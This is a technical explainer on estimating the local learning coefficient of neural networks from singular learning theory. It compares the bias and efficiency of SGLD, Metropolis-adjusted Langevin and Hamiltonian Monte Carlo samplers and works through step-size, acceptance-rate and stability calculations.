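# Metropolis-adjusted Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for estimating learning coefficients

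## What is the learning coefficient, and why does measuring it require a sampler?

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes how many parameter settings near a trained model's own do almost as well. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters the data don't fully determine. Neural networks are such models, and researchers now use LLC estimates to track how they change during training. For almost all realistic networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it with a random walk through parameter space, and the estimate depends on how good the walk is.

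A statistical model gives each data point x a probability p(x|w) that depends on a vector w of d parameters; in a neural network, w is the list of all the weights. The likelihood of w is the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset of n points. The training loss L_n(w) is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, divided by n, which equals the average of −log p(x|w) over the dataset. The population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the distribution that produced the data, and L_n(w) approaches it as n grows. The posterior is a prior density over parameters multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled so that the total probability is one. It puts most of its probability on parameters that fit the data well.

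Classical theory assumes that different parameters always give different distributions, and that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in w, is invertible everywhere. A model that breaks either assumption is singular. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) classes neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models as singular. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes one simple way this can happen. If one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any value without changing the output. The loss then has a degenerate minimum, where the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has at least one zero eigenvalue.

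### How fast the good region shrinks

Take a minimum w* of the population loss and a small tolerance δ. Let V(δ) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than δ. As δ goes to zero, this volume follows the law

V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use this law as the definition of λ at w*. The integer m, the multiplicity, governs the logarithmic factor. When m is 1, λ has a reading in bits: it is the extra information needed to specify the good region each time the tolerance halves. At a non-degenerate minimum the good region is an ellipsoid with radius of order √δ, so λ is d/2 and m is 1. Degeneracy lowers λ, and a lower λ means more room.

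The table compares four losses in two parameters, each with its minimum at the origin. The last column gives the area of the good region at δ = 0.0001, inside a square of area 4.

| Loss | Hessian at the origin | λ | m | Area at δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | invertible | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | zero | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| w₁² w₂² | zero | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| w₁² w₂⁴ | zero | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 |

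For w₁² + w₂², the good region is a disc of area πδ, so λ = 1. For w₁² w₂⁴, it is a cross around the two axes. Every point in the square with |w₂| below δ^(1/4) qualifies, and these points form a strip of area 4δ^(1/4). The rest of the cross adds about as much again, so λ = 1/4. Reducing the tolerance δ by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor but the cross's area only about tenfold.

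The Hessian does not determine that 1/4. The lowest-order term of w₁² w₂⁴ has degree six, so all its second derivatives vanish at the origin, as do those of the two losses above it in the table. The three losses therefore have the same Hessian there but not the same λ. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares the general law with the classical volume formula, which has the determinant of the Hessian in its denominator. Here that determinant is zero. The Hessian is still enough if the loss is exactly flat along some directions and quadratic along all the others, because λ is then half the Hessian's rank, which counts the curved directions. But a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power adds 1/4 to λ, and the Hessian cannot distinguish it from a flat direction.

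Resolution of singularities, a method from algebraic geometry, gives λ exactly. It changes coordinates so that the excess loss becomes a product of powers, and λ follows from the exponents. This is difficult even for small problems. Watanabe treats a three-parameter neural network with excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which takes four separate coordinate systems and yields λ = 3/4, half the classical value of 3/2. An algorithm for models with only two parameters was still a research result in 2026 (*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*). Broadly applicable formulas for three-layer networks remain largely unknown, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). The useful exception is the deep linear network (DLN), a stack of weight matrices with no activation functions between them, for which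 Aoyagi derived the learning coefficient in 2024; for other models, people estimate it.

### Reading an exponent off an average

The estimator in use is based on Watanabe's 2012 paper on model comparison. It uses a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power β, the inverse temperature. At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and smaller values flatten it. Watanabe proved that at β = 1/log n the posterior average of nL_n(w) exceeds its value at the best parameter by λ log n, plus terms that grow more slowly with n. We can therefore estimate λ by dividing the excess by log n, without knowing the true distribution or resolving any singularity.

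It may seem odd that an average loss should reveal a volume exponent. The argument is short if one ignores, for a moment, the difference between L_n and L and the logarithmic factor in the volume law. Write t = nβ, and let s be the excess loss of a parameter drawn from the posterior. The volume of parameters with excess loss close to s is the derivative of V, which is proportional to s^(λ−1). The posterior weights each of them by exp(−ts). So s has a density proportional to

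s^(λ−1) exp(−ts)

which is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t. Multiply the mean by t and λ comes out; the constant c has cancelled. Put in words, there is more volume at higher loss, which pushes random draws uphill, while the exponential weight holds them down. The faster the volume grows with the loss, the higher the draws settle on average. Watanabe's proof follows the same route and carries the logarithm and the random gap between L_n and L along with it. The small β matters there because it damps the effect of that gap, though only fully as n goes to infinity.

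Watanabe's average runs over the whole parameter space. Someone who has trained a network usually wants to know about the one solution that training reached, and there may be many other solutions elsewhere, some of them more degenerate. Lau and colleagues therefore added a term that ties the draws to w*. Their localised posterior has density proportional to

exp(−t L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and the LLC estimate is

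λ̂ = t (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

with the average E taken under that density, and t usually set to n / log n. The localisation strength γ acts like a spring. If it is too weak, the draws can wander off to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can even turn negative. If it is too strong, the spring drowns out the loss, and the draws say little about the geometry.

For a purely quadratic loss with the spring included, each direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · tμ/(tμ + γ) to the estimate. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives this formula in slightly different notation. A direction contributes nearly the full half when tμ is much larger than γ, a quarter when they are equal, and almost nothing when the direction is very flat. With a million data points, t is about 72,000, so at γ = 1 (the value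 Lau and colleagues used for their deep linear networks) even quite gentle curvature adds noticeably to the estimate.

Estimation is harder for large language models. Ji and colleagues report that in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the standard localisation lets each weight move by several times its own magnitude, which changes the model's predictions. Localisation strong enough to prevent this produces an estimate that reflects only the localisation. Changing the sampler would not fix this, because the problem is in the distribution being sampled.

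### Why the average needs a Markov chain

The average in λ̂ is an integral over d dimensions. For a network of a hundred weights, a grid with ten values per weight would need 10^100 points. Drawing independent points from the Gaussian part of the density and reweighting them by their loss also works poorly in high dimensions, because nearly all the points land where the loss is high and contribute almost nothing to the average. There is no general method for drawing independent points from the localised posterior itself.

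Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this problem. A Markov chain is a sequence of parameter vectors in which a random rule generates each vector from the previous one. The rules relevant here use only the loss, its gradient or both, so they don't require the density's normalising constant. The average of L_n along the chain then estimates the integral.

A handful of terms describe how well that works:

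- The **stationary distribution** is the one the chain leaves unchanged: if the current point follows it, so does the next. A well-built chain approaches it from any reasonable start.
- **Burn-in**, or warmup, is the early stretch of the chain, which still depends on the starting point and which the user throws away.
- **Mixing** is the chain's movement around the distribution. A chain that mixes slowly needs many steps to get from one part to another.
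- **Autocorrelation** is the correlation between draws a given number of steps apart. It is usually positive, so a chain of 1,000 draws carries less information than 1,000 independent ones.
- The **effective sample size** is the number of independent draws that would give an average of the same precision. It differs from one measured quantity to another.
- **R-hat** compares several chains. It divides the spread of all their draws pooled together by the typical spread within a single chain, and it should be close to 1.

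Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, distinguish two kinds of error: bias from starting the chain in the wrong place, which burn-in reduces, and variance from the chain's finite length, which more draws reduce. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400.

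Variance is often the smaller problem when estimating the LLC. Under the gamma distribution above, t times the excess loss has mean λ and standard deviation √λ. If λ is 100, an effective sample size of 400 gives a standard error of about 0.5.

Bias is harder to deal with. The chain normally starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and the loss has to rise to its typical level, so stopping too soon gives an estimate that is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that the estimate can be seriously low even when the recorded loss is rising only slowly, and in their deep linear networks they discarded the first 90 per cent of every chain. Starting every chain at w* also makes R-hat less reliable. Vehtari and colleagues advise starting the chains far apart, so that agreement between them is evidence of convergence. Chains that all start at w* can agree even though none has moved very far.

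R-hat also cannot detect that chains have the wrong stationary distribution, because several such chains will agree with each other. The usual sampler for LLC estimates, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is susceptible to this problem because it takes noisy gradient steps computed on small batches of data, with no check on the error that each step introduces. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) concludes that the SGLD-based estimate is probably biased however long the chain runs, by an amount that depends on the step size.

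### What the estimates are for

Most applications track λ̂ through training and look for changes. Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the model first learns common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. Later it develops attention heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. The fifth stage is distinct, but its main changes are undetermined. Ji and colleagues report that related methods have since been applied to language models with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion.

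Other studies compare networks after training. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, under different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. Most of these runs reached zero training loss, so the loss could not be used to distinguish them. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Barajas-Solano (2026) estimated the LLC of small networks trained to solve a heat equation. The estimate was about 9.5 every time, although the weights differed greatly between runs. That study used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which works on the full dataset.

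Estimates of the learning coefficient can be checked against the known λ in a deep linear network, but not in ResNet18 or a language model, where λ is unknown. Lau and colleagues therefore advise comparing estimates made under the same settings and not reading much into any single value. This is sound if the sampler's error is roughly the same in everything compared, because a constant error cancels out of a difference. But the error of a Langevin step depends on how sharply the loss curves, which changes during training. A rise in λ̂ could then come partly from the network and partly from the sampler, and one can't tell from the estimate alone how much comes from each.

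Samplers without this flaw have existed for decades. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), of which NUTS is a form, accept or reject each proposed move so that their stationary distribution is exactly the localised posterior. In their standard form they need the whole dataset at every step, whereas SGLD needs only a small batch. Would the extra computation make learning coefficient estimates more trustworthy?

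## What does an accept-or-reject step correct in Langevin sampling?

SGLD and MALA both take a short step down the gradient and add Gaussian noise, but only MALA then accepts or rejects the move. How much this test helps depends on how wrong the untested moves are, which can be calculated exactly for a quadratic loss with a few lines of algebra.

Let U(w) = t L_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², so that the localised posterior is proportional to exp(−U(w)). Low U means high probability.

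### From a diffusion to SGLD

The Langevin diffusion is a continuous random motion that has the localised posterior as its stationary distribution:

dW = −½ ∇U(W) ds + dB

Here s is time and B is Brownian motion, a random path whose displacement over a time s is Gaussian with variance s in each coordinate. If particles are distributed according to the posterior, with density π proportional to exp(−U), the drift term carries probability downhill in U at a rate ½π∇U. The random term spreads particles from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate ½∇π. Since ∇π equals −π∇U for this density, the spreading carries probability uphill exactly as fast as the drift carries it down, so the posterior is stationary.

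A computer can't follow a continuous path. The simplest approximation holds the gradient fixed for a short time ε:

w' = w − (ε/2)∇U(w) + √ε ξ

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This is the unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA), an idea that Hitchcock and Hoogland trace to a 1981 paper by Parisi. The gradient really changes along the way, so the step lands in slightly the wrong place. These errors do not average out over a long chain. They give it a different stationary distribution.

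ULA still needs the gradient over the whole dataset. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with an estimate from a small random batch, which turns ULA into SGLD. With L_b for the average loss on a batch of b examples, the version for LLC estimation is

w' = w − (ε/2)[t∇L_b(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε ξ

Welling and Teh intended the step size ε to shrink towards zero, slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. The injected noise has variance ε, while the noise from the batch has variance proportional to ε², so the injected noise eventually dominates. The error from holding the gradient fixed during each step also vanishes. They tested this on a two-parameter mixture model with 100 data points, using one data point per step and making 10,000 passes through the data while ε fell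 from 0.01 to 0.0001. The draws very accurately reproduced the posterior, which had two separate peaks.

A chain with shrinking steps moves more and more slowly. As a compromise, Welling and Teh suggested holding ε constant once it is so small that a test like MALA's would rarely reject a step. LLC estimation normally uses a constant ε from the start, so the convergence argument doesn't apply. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, acknowledge that the method loses its formal guarantee of unbiased sampling because it uses minibatch gradients.

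### The size of the error in a quadratic direction

Take a single direction in which U = ½aw². If the training loss has curvature μ in that direction, a is tμ + γ, and assume that γ is negligible. A ULA step multiplies w by (1 − εa/2) and adds noise of variance ε. Once the variance of w has settled at some value s², another step must leave it there:

s² = (1 − εa/2)² s² + ε, which gives s² = 1 / (a(1 − εa/4))

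The correct variance is 1/a, so ULA spreads too widely. The direction contributes ½as² to the LLC estimate, and this should be ½ but comes out as ½/(1 − εa/4). If εa reaches 4 the chain never settles at all. (When gradients grow faster than linearly, as in deep linear networks, ULA can diverge at any step size.)

Now let the gradient carry extra noise of variance v from the choice of batch. The step multiplies that noise by ε/2, so the variance added per step rises from ε to ε + ε²v/4. The stationary variance becomes

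s² = (1 + εv/4) / (a(1 − εa/4))

Ten such directions with a = 100 truly contribute 5 to λ. At ε = 0.004, discretisation alone raises the estimated contribution to 5.56, and adding gradient noise with v = 100 raises it to 6.11. The table repeats the calculation for other step sizes. Its last column gives the number of steps a noiseless chain started at w* needs before the expected excess loss is within 1 per cent of its final value.

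| ε | ULA (v = 0) | SGLD (v = 100) | Steps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 1 |
| 0.004 | 5.56 | 6.11 | 11 |
| 0.002 | 5.26 | 5.53 | 22 |
| 0.0004 | 5.05 | 5.10 | 114 |

Smaller steps fix the bias but require a longer chain. This would be tolerable if all directions had the same curvature, but in a neural network the steepest direction limits the step size ε, and the flattest directions determine how long the chain has to be.

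The error also depends on a, so it may not cancel when we compare checkpoints. Suppose training raises a from 50 to 100 in all ten directions and changes nothing else. The true λ stays at 5, but the ULA estimate at ε = 0.004 rises from 5.26 to 5.56.

A gradient noise of v = 100 is a mild assumption. Welling and Teh use the standard approximation that, when a model fits the data well, the variance of one example's gradient is about equal to the curvature μ of the loss. Under this approximation, the noise in t∇L_b has variance t²μ/b = (t/b)a, so v equals a only if the batch has about t examples. With a million data points (t ≈ 72,000), a batch of 512 gives v ≈ 141a. At ε = 0.004, the ten directions would then contribute 84 to the estimate instead of 5. Limiting the effect of gradient noise to 1 per cent would require a step size of about 0.000003.

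Two things reduce this problem. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has small gradients on each of them near w*, so v is far below the approximation there. Practitioners also often choose a smaller t, which cuts the gradient noise but changes the distribution that the chain is supposed to sample. The example code in *DevInterp*, a Python library for LLC estimation from the research organisation Timaeus, sets t to 30. Sensitivity to batch size is a common complaint about stochastic-gradient samplers, and *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, by Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, proposes a different update rule because of it.

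### How the Metropolis test removes the bias

MALA treats the ULA step as a proposal. Given the current point w, the proposal w' has the Gaussian density

q(w'|w) ∝ exp(−‖w' − w + (ε/2)∇U(w)‖² / (2ε))

and MALA accepts it with probability

α(w, w') = min(1, r), where r = [exp(−U(w')) q(w|w')] / [exp(−U(w)) q(w'|w)]

If the test fails, the chain stays at w for another step, and w counts again in the average. Beginners sometimes drop these repeats, which brings the bias back.

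The ratio compares two journeys. Its denominator is the probability density of being at w and proposing w', and its numerator is that of being at w' and proposing w. Multiply the density of being at w by that of proposing w' and by the chance of accepting, and the result is

π(w) q(w'|w) α(w, w') = min( π(w) q(w'|w), π(w') q(w|w') )

The right-hand side doesn't change when w and w' are swapped. So if the chain's current point follows π, moves from w to w' are as frequent as moves from w' to w for every pair of points, a property called detailed balance. Every region then gains as much probability as it loses, and rejected moves leave the chain where it is, so the next point also follows π. This argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the proposal, so a bad step size makes MALA slow but doesn't change its stationary distribution.

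Writing out the Gaussian densities shows what the test penalises. Titsias, in *Optimal Preconditioning and Fisher Adaptive Langevin Sampling*, gives a simplified form of the ratio, which for plain MALA becomes

log r = −[U(w') − U(w)] + ½(w' − w)·[∇U(w) + ∇U(w')] − (ε/8)[‖∇U(w')‖² − ‖∇U(w)‖²]

The second term approximates the change in U using the average of the gradients at the two ends of the step. This approximation is exact when U is quadratic, so the first two terms cancel and only the third remains. Along a direction with curvature a, the third term equals −(εa²/8)(w'² − w²).

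The stationary density of ULA in this direction is the correct density multiplied by exp(εa²w²/8), a factor that grows away from the minimum and accounts for the excess spread. The accept-or-reject step corrects this by making outward moves less likely by the same factor. With this step, the ten directions contribute a total of 5 at any step size.

A sampler is exact in the limit if, at a fixed step size, its averages converge to those of the target as the chain grows. MALA has this property because it leaves the target distribution unchanged and its Gaussian noise can, in principle, move it anywhere. SGLD at a fixed step size does not, since a longer chain only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Exactness in the limit does not determine how long a chain must be to give accurate averages.

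### What the test leaves in place

The accept-or-reject step removes the discretisation error and the effect of minibatch noise on the chain's movement. It does not shorten burn-in, so a chain that starts at w* and stops too soon still gives an estimate that is too low.

If we add ten much flatter directions to the example, with a = 0.1 and still negligible localisation, they also contribute 5, so the true total is 10. At ε = 0.004, each step reduces the chain's dependence on its starting point in these directions by only 0.02 per cent, and their expected contribution averaged over the first 1,000 steps is 0.88. An SGLD chain whose steep directions have v = 100 therefore gives an estimate of about 7.0. MALA with the same step size and length gives at most about 5.9, which is further from the true total, because it corrects the error in the steep directions but moves through the flat ones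 no faster.

The exact method gives the worse answer here because SGLD's upward bias partly offsets the downward bias from the short chain. When two samplers give different estimates for a network whose λ is unknown, we can't assume the exact one is closer to the truth without checking that its chain has settled.

Starting at w* causes a further problem for MALA but not for SGLD. The gradient is zero there, so the first proposal is pure noise. For d directions of equal curvature, log r is approximately −d(εa)²/8. With a million directions and the step size that is most efficient once the chain has settled (about εa = 0.027), log r is about −92, and the chance of accepting is around one in 10^40. The chain would stay at w* indefinitely, giving an LLC estimate of zero. Even with a thousand directions and the most efficient step size for that number, the chance is only about one in 10,000.

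One can fix this by taking smaller steps during burn-in, with ε shrinking as d^(−1/2), or by leaving the accept-or-reject test off until the loss has reached its typical level. Welling and Teh mention a version of the second option, in which SGLD is used for burn-in and then replaced by a sampler that makes better use of the whole dataset.

The accept-or-reject test makes the chain's stationary distribution proportional to exp(−U). It also can't correct errors in U that come from the user's choice of t and γ or from using the training loss in place of the population loss.

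Minibatches also cause an error unrelated to the chain's movement. SGLD users often record the loss on each batch rather than on the full dataset, which adds no error on average if the batch is fresh. But Hitchcock and Hoogland also take the baseline L_n(w*) from the first batch, and the noise in that baseline does not shrink as the chain runs longer. Computing the full loss once at w* removes that noise for any sampler.

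### Choosing the step size

Unlike SGLD's, MALA's step size ε doesn't affect the answer in the limit of many steps, but a large ε makes the sampler reject proposals constantly and a small ε makes it move slowly.

In the quadratic example, log r is a sum of d small terms, one per direction, each with a variance of about (εa)³/16. The acceptance rate depends on the variance of the sum, so ε has to shrink in proportion to d^(−1/3) to keep the rate steady as d grows. Roberts and Rosenthal (1995), in *Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions*, proved this for targets whose coordinates are independent and identically distributed with a smooth density. The number of steps needed then grows as d^(1/3). It grows as d for random-walk Metropolis, which proposes moves by adding noise without using the gradient. With a million parameters, these factors are 100 and 1,000,000.

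Their theorem also gives the best acceptance rate, 0.574, regardless of which smooth density the coordinates share. One can therefore tune ε by measuring the acceptance rate and adjusting ε until the rate is close to 0.574. Efficiency stays fairly high for acceptance rates between 0.4 and 0.8. In simulations with Gaussian coordinates, the optimum was already very close to 0.574 in five dimensions. For a skewed density in ten dimensions, the optimum was below 0.5, but tuning to 0.574 still achieved more than 95 per cent of the best efficiency.

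It is less clear how far this carries over to a neural network. Breyer, Piccioni and Scarlatti (2004), in *Optimal Scaling of MALA for Nonlinear Regression*, extended the d^(−1/3) rule to the posteriors of one class of nonlinear regression models, so the rule does not require independence. Smoothness seems to matter more. In simulations by Roberts and Rosenthal where the log density was continuous but had kinks, the best acceptance rate was probably below 0.574. Networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs, have such kinks in their loss, although averaging over many examples blurs them. The theorem also assumes that the chain starts in its stationary distribution, which a chain started at w* does not.

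Nagata and Mototake (2024) point out in *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm When Parameters Are Non-identifiable* that the classical theory of acceptance rates assumes a regular model, so it may not apply to singular ones. They derive the rate without that assumption for random-walk Metropolis with large steps in one coordinate at a time. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the acceptance rate for moves in w₁ hardly depends on the dataset size n, while the rate for moves in w₂ falls roughly as log n / n^(1/4). They confirmed this pattern in simulations. A step size that suits both coordinates on a small dataset will therefore be wrong for one of them on a large dataset. This result doesn't translate directly to MALA, but it suggests treating the acceptance rate of 0.574 as a starting point.

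Unequal curvature is a problem even for regular models. The usual remedy is preconditioning, which uses a matrix to lengthen steps in flat directions and shorten them in steep ones. Titsias shows that, by one natural criterion, the best matrix is the inverse of the average outer product of the gradients of U, and describes a version of MALA that estimates this matrix as it runs. Each update takes on the order of d² operations. For a network with a million weights, the matrix would have 10^12 entries, so only approximations that need less computation and memory are practical.

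### Why a batch is not enough for the test

The ratio r contains exp(−t[L_n(w') − L_n(w)]), and L_n is an average over the whole dataset. A batch gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in loss but a biased estimate of the acceptance probability, because exponentiating a noisy number inflates its average and the cut-off at 1 distorts it further. A chain that used this estimate would again have the wrong stationary distribution.

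The factor t amplifies the noise. Suppose the change in loss from a move has a standard deviation of only 0.001 across examples. With t = 72,000 and the same 512 examples at both points, the estimated exponent has a typical error of about 3, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 20.

MALA could compute the gradient for its proposal from a random batch and remain exact, provided that it used the same batch for q(w'|w) and q(w|w') and the full dataset for the loss. The proposals would be worse, and more of them would be rejected. Standard MALA computes both the loss and the gradient on the full dataset. Each step needs one new evaluation of both, because the chain already has their values at the current point. With a million examples, each step uses about 2,000 times as much data as an SGLD step with a batch of 512.

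The per-step comparison overstates SGLD's advantage, though. Welling and Teh estimate that once ε is small enough for the injected noise to dominate, SGLD needs on the order of n/b steps to cross the posterior, or about one pass through the dataset. They concede that the method is "not a silver bullet".

### An acceptance rate for a chain that never rejects

SGLD users can still calculate the probability α that MALA would have accepted each of their steps. Version 1 of Timaeus' DevInterp library offers this as a diagnostic. After each SGLD step, the code computes α from the last two parameter vectors, their gradients and their losses, and records the result. It keeps every step regardless of α. At the end, it returns all the recorded values with their mean and standard deviation. This adds little computation, since the sampler has already computed all the inputs.

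Furman and Lau recommend adjusting the step size until the mean acceptance probability is between 0.9 and 0.95. They caution that this is not a true acceptance probability when computed with minibatches, and that too small a step size leads to underestimates of the learning coefficient. The recommended range is well above MALA's target of 0.574 because SGLD keeps the moves that MALA would have rejected, whereas frequent rejections only slow MALA down.

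Lau and colleagues plotted the mean acceptance for all their deep linear networks. They tuned the SGLD settings once for each range of model sizes, and acceptance still varied widely within a range. They attribute this to differences in local geometry between networks and between regions of parameter space, and suggest that low acceptance may indicate a poor estimate. The diagnostic is probably most useful for finding runs where the step size was badly wrong, which it does with little extra computation.

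A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence, because it reflects the total error over all directions, whereas the relative bias of λ̂ depends on the error per direction. There is therefore no fixed conversion between them. In the example with ten directions of curvature 100, MALA at ε = 0.004 would accept a little over 90 per cent of proposals, which is inside the recommended range, yet the ULA estimate is 11 per cent too high. With a million directions of equal curvature, the same acceptance rate would correspond to an error of about 0.2 per cent.

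The two losses in the formula come from different minibatches, and the resulting noise can be much larger than the effect being measured. If the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.1, then with t = 72,000 and batches of 512 the exponent fluctuates by about 450 even when the parameters don't change. The computed probability then jumps between almost 0 and 1, and its mean depends little on the step size. The noise is much smaller when t is small or when the network fits every example almost perfectly, so the diagnostic works best on problems like noise-free regression and worst on tasks like language modelling, where losses vary a lot between examples.

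A reliable warning that the step size is too large would be valuable, because Hitchcock and Hoogland found, for attention heads in a small language model, that SGLD can then return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious sign of trouble. In the documentation for version 1.2 of DevInterp, van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) describe LLC estimation as "more of an art than a science" and direct users to a notebook of diagnostics.

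Version 2, released in 2026, appears to have dropped the acceptance rate. Its documentation lists no such diagnostic, and the release replaces the callback system that the old diagnostic ran on. Users get the loss at every step and a guide to choosing the sampling settings. Calculating the acceptance rate from the loss also requires the parameters and gradients, so anyone who wants it would have to add code to save them during the run.

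## How do Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and NUTS move, and when do their trajectories fail?

MALA draws new noise at every step, so it keeps changing direction and moves slowly through flat regions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the parameter vector as a particle with momentum and simulates its motion for many steps before accepting or rejecting the move. NUTS is a variant of HMC that sets the number of steps automatically. In both methods, the simulation becomes unstable where the loss curves too sharply for the step size.

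### A particle moving over the loss

Treat w as the position of a particle with unit mass and U(w) as its potential energy. Add a momentum vector p with one entry per weight. The total energy, or Hamiltonian, is

H(w, p) = U(w) + ½‖p‖²

The particle moves according to dw/ds = p and dp/ds = −∇U(w), where s is time. It speeds up as it goes downhill and slows down as it climbs. H stays constant because its rate of change is ∇U·p − p·∇U = 0.

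If the pair (w, p) has density proportional to exp(−H), then w follows the localised posterior and p is an independent standard normal vector. HMC samples the pair and discards p. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a new p from the standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the motion for L steps of length η.
3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise stay at the old w and count it again.

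A perfect simulation would keep H constant, and HMC would accept every move. The simulation in use is the leapfrog method, which approximates one step of length η by

p½ = p − (η/2)∇U(w)

w' = w + η p½

p' = p½ − (η/2)∇U(w')

Each line changes only w or only p, by an amount that depends on the other. This shifts points without squeezing them together, so leapfrog preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta. It is also reversible, because flipping the sign of the final momentum and running the same number of steps retraces the path. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, shows that these two properties make the acceptance rule valid however inaccurate the simulation is. A small region and the region it maps to have equal volume, so the probability flowing in each direction between them is that volume times the smaller of exp(−H_start) and exp(−H_end). This is detailed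 balance again, so HMC is exact in the limit, unless the path length is one that always returns the particle to where it began.

L leapfrog steps need L new gradients over the whole dataset, but the acceptance rule needs the loss only at the two ends.

Without new momentum in each iteration, U could never exceed the initial value of H. LLC estimates depend on how far U rises above its value at w*, because that rise, minus the spring term, is t times the excess loss. A chain that starts at w* has no excess potential energy, and the random momentum supplies d/2 of kinetic energy on average. On a quadratic loss, a long path of random length divides the total about equally between potential and kinetic energy. Each path therefore halves the gap between the average U and its correct value, and less than 1 per cent of the gap remains after seven accepted paths.

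### One leapfrog step is a MALA step

Set L = 1 and substitute the first leapfrog line into the second:

w' = w − (η²/2)∇U(w) + η p

This is the Langevin proposal with ε = η² and p in place of the noise ξ. The acceptance rules also agree. Solving for the momentum gives p = (w' − w + (η²/2)∇U(w))/η, so exp(−½‖p‖²) is proportional to the proposal density q(w'|w). Likewise, exp(−½‖p'‖²) is proportional to q(w|w'), and the energy rule reduces to MALA's ratio r. MALA is therefore HMC with the shortest possible path, and any difference in performance comes from HMC's use of longer paths.

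### Why long paths beat a random walk

The steepest direction limits the step size in both methods. After k steps, a random walk has typically moved about √k step lengths, while a particle that keeps its direction has moved about k. Neal estimates that the gain over a random walk is roughly the ratio of the largest standard deviation to the smallest.

He tested this on 100 independent normal variables with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1.00. HMC used paths of 150 leapfrog steps, and random-walk Metropolis made 150 updates for each HMC path. HMC's errors in the estimated means were about ten times smaller than random-walk Metropolis's, except for the few narrowest variables.

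HMC needs far fewer steps than MALA in the earlier example, which has ten directions of curvature 100 and ten of curvature 0.1. At ε = 0.004, MALA needs about 5,000 steps to reduce its correlation with the starting point in the flat directions to 37 per cent. The equivalent leapfrog step for HMC is η ≈ 0.063. A particle in a flat direction oscillates with a period of about 20 time units, and after a quarter of a period, or 79 leapfrog steps, its position depends only on the random momentum. HMC would accept about 87 per cent of such paths.

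With 1,000 gradient evaluations, starting from w*, MALA's expected estimate was at most 5.9, against a true value of 10. HMC can run twelve paths with the same number of evaluations. If the path lengths vary at random by about 20 per cent, averaging over the twelve end points gives a little over 9, without discarding any burn-in.

In Neal's 100-variable test with a fixed step size, the variables with standard deviations near 0.31 and 0.62 hardly changed in magnitude, because 150 steps took them through almost exactly a full or half cycle. Randomly varying the step size or the number of steps from one trajectory to the next prevents this.

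### The stability limit

In a direction where U = ½aw², substitution shows that every leapfrog step leaves one quantity exactly unchanged:

p² + a(1 − η²a/4) w²

If η²a is below 4, both terms are positive, so the simulated particle stays on an ellipse however long the path is. If η²a is above 4, the second term is negative, and w and p can grow together without limit. A stable path therefore requires η√a < 2, which is the same as the condition εa < 4 that the unadjusted Langevin chain had to meet to settle.

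The conserved quantity also gives the energy error. After any number of steps it is

H_end − H_start = (η²a²/8)(w_end² − w_start²)

which is the term that MALA's test penalises, with ε = η². The number of steps does not appear, so below the limit a path of a thousand steps is about as likely to be accepted as a path of ten.

The energy error changes abruptly at the limit. When a = 1 and a particle starts at the minimum with a momentum of 1, its energy error never exceeds 4.7 at η = 1.9. At η = 2.1, the error passes 1,000 on the sixth step and grows about 3.5-fold with each further step.

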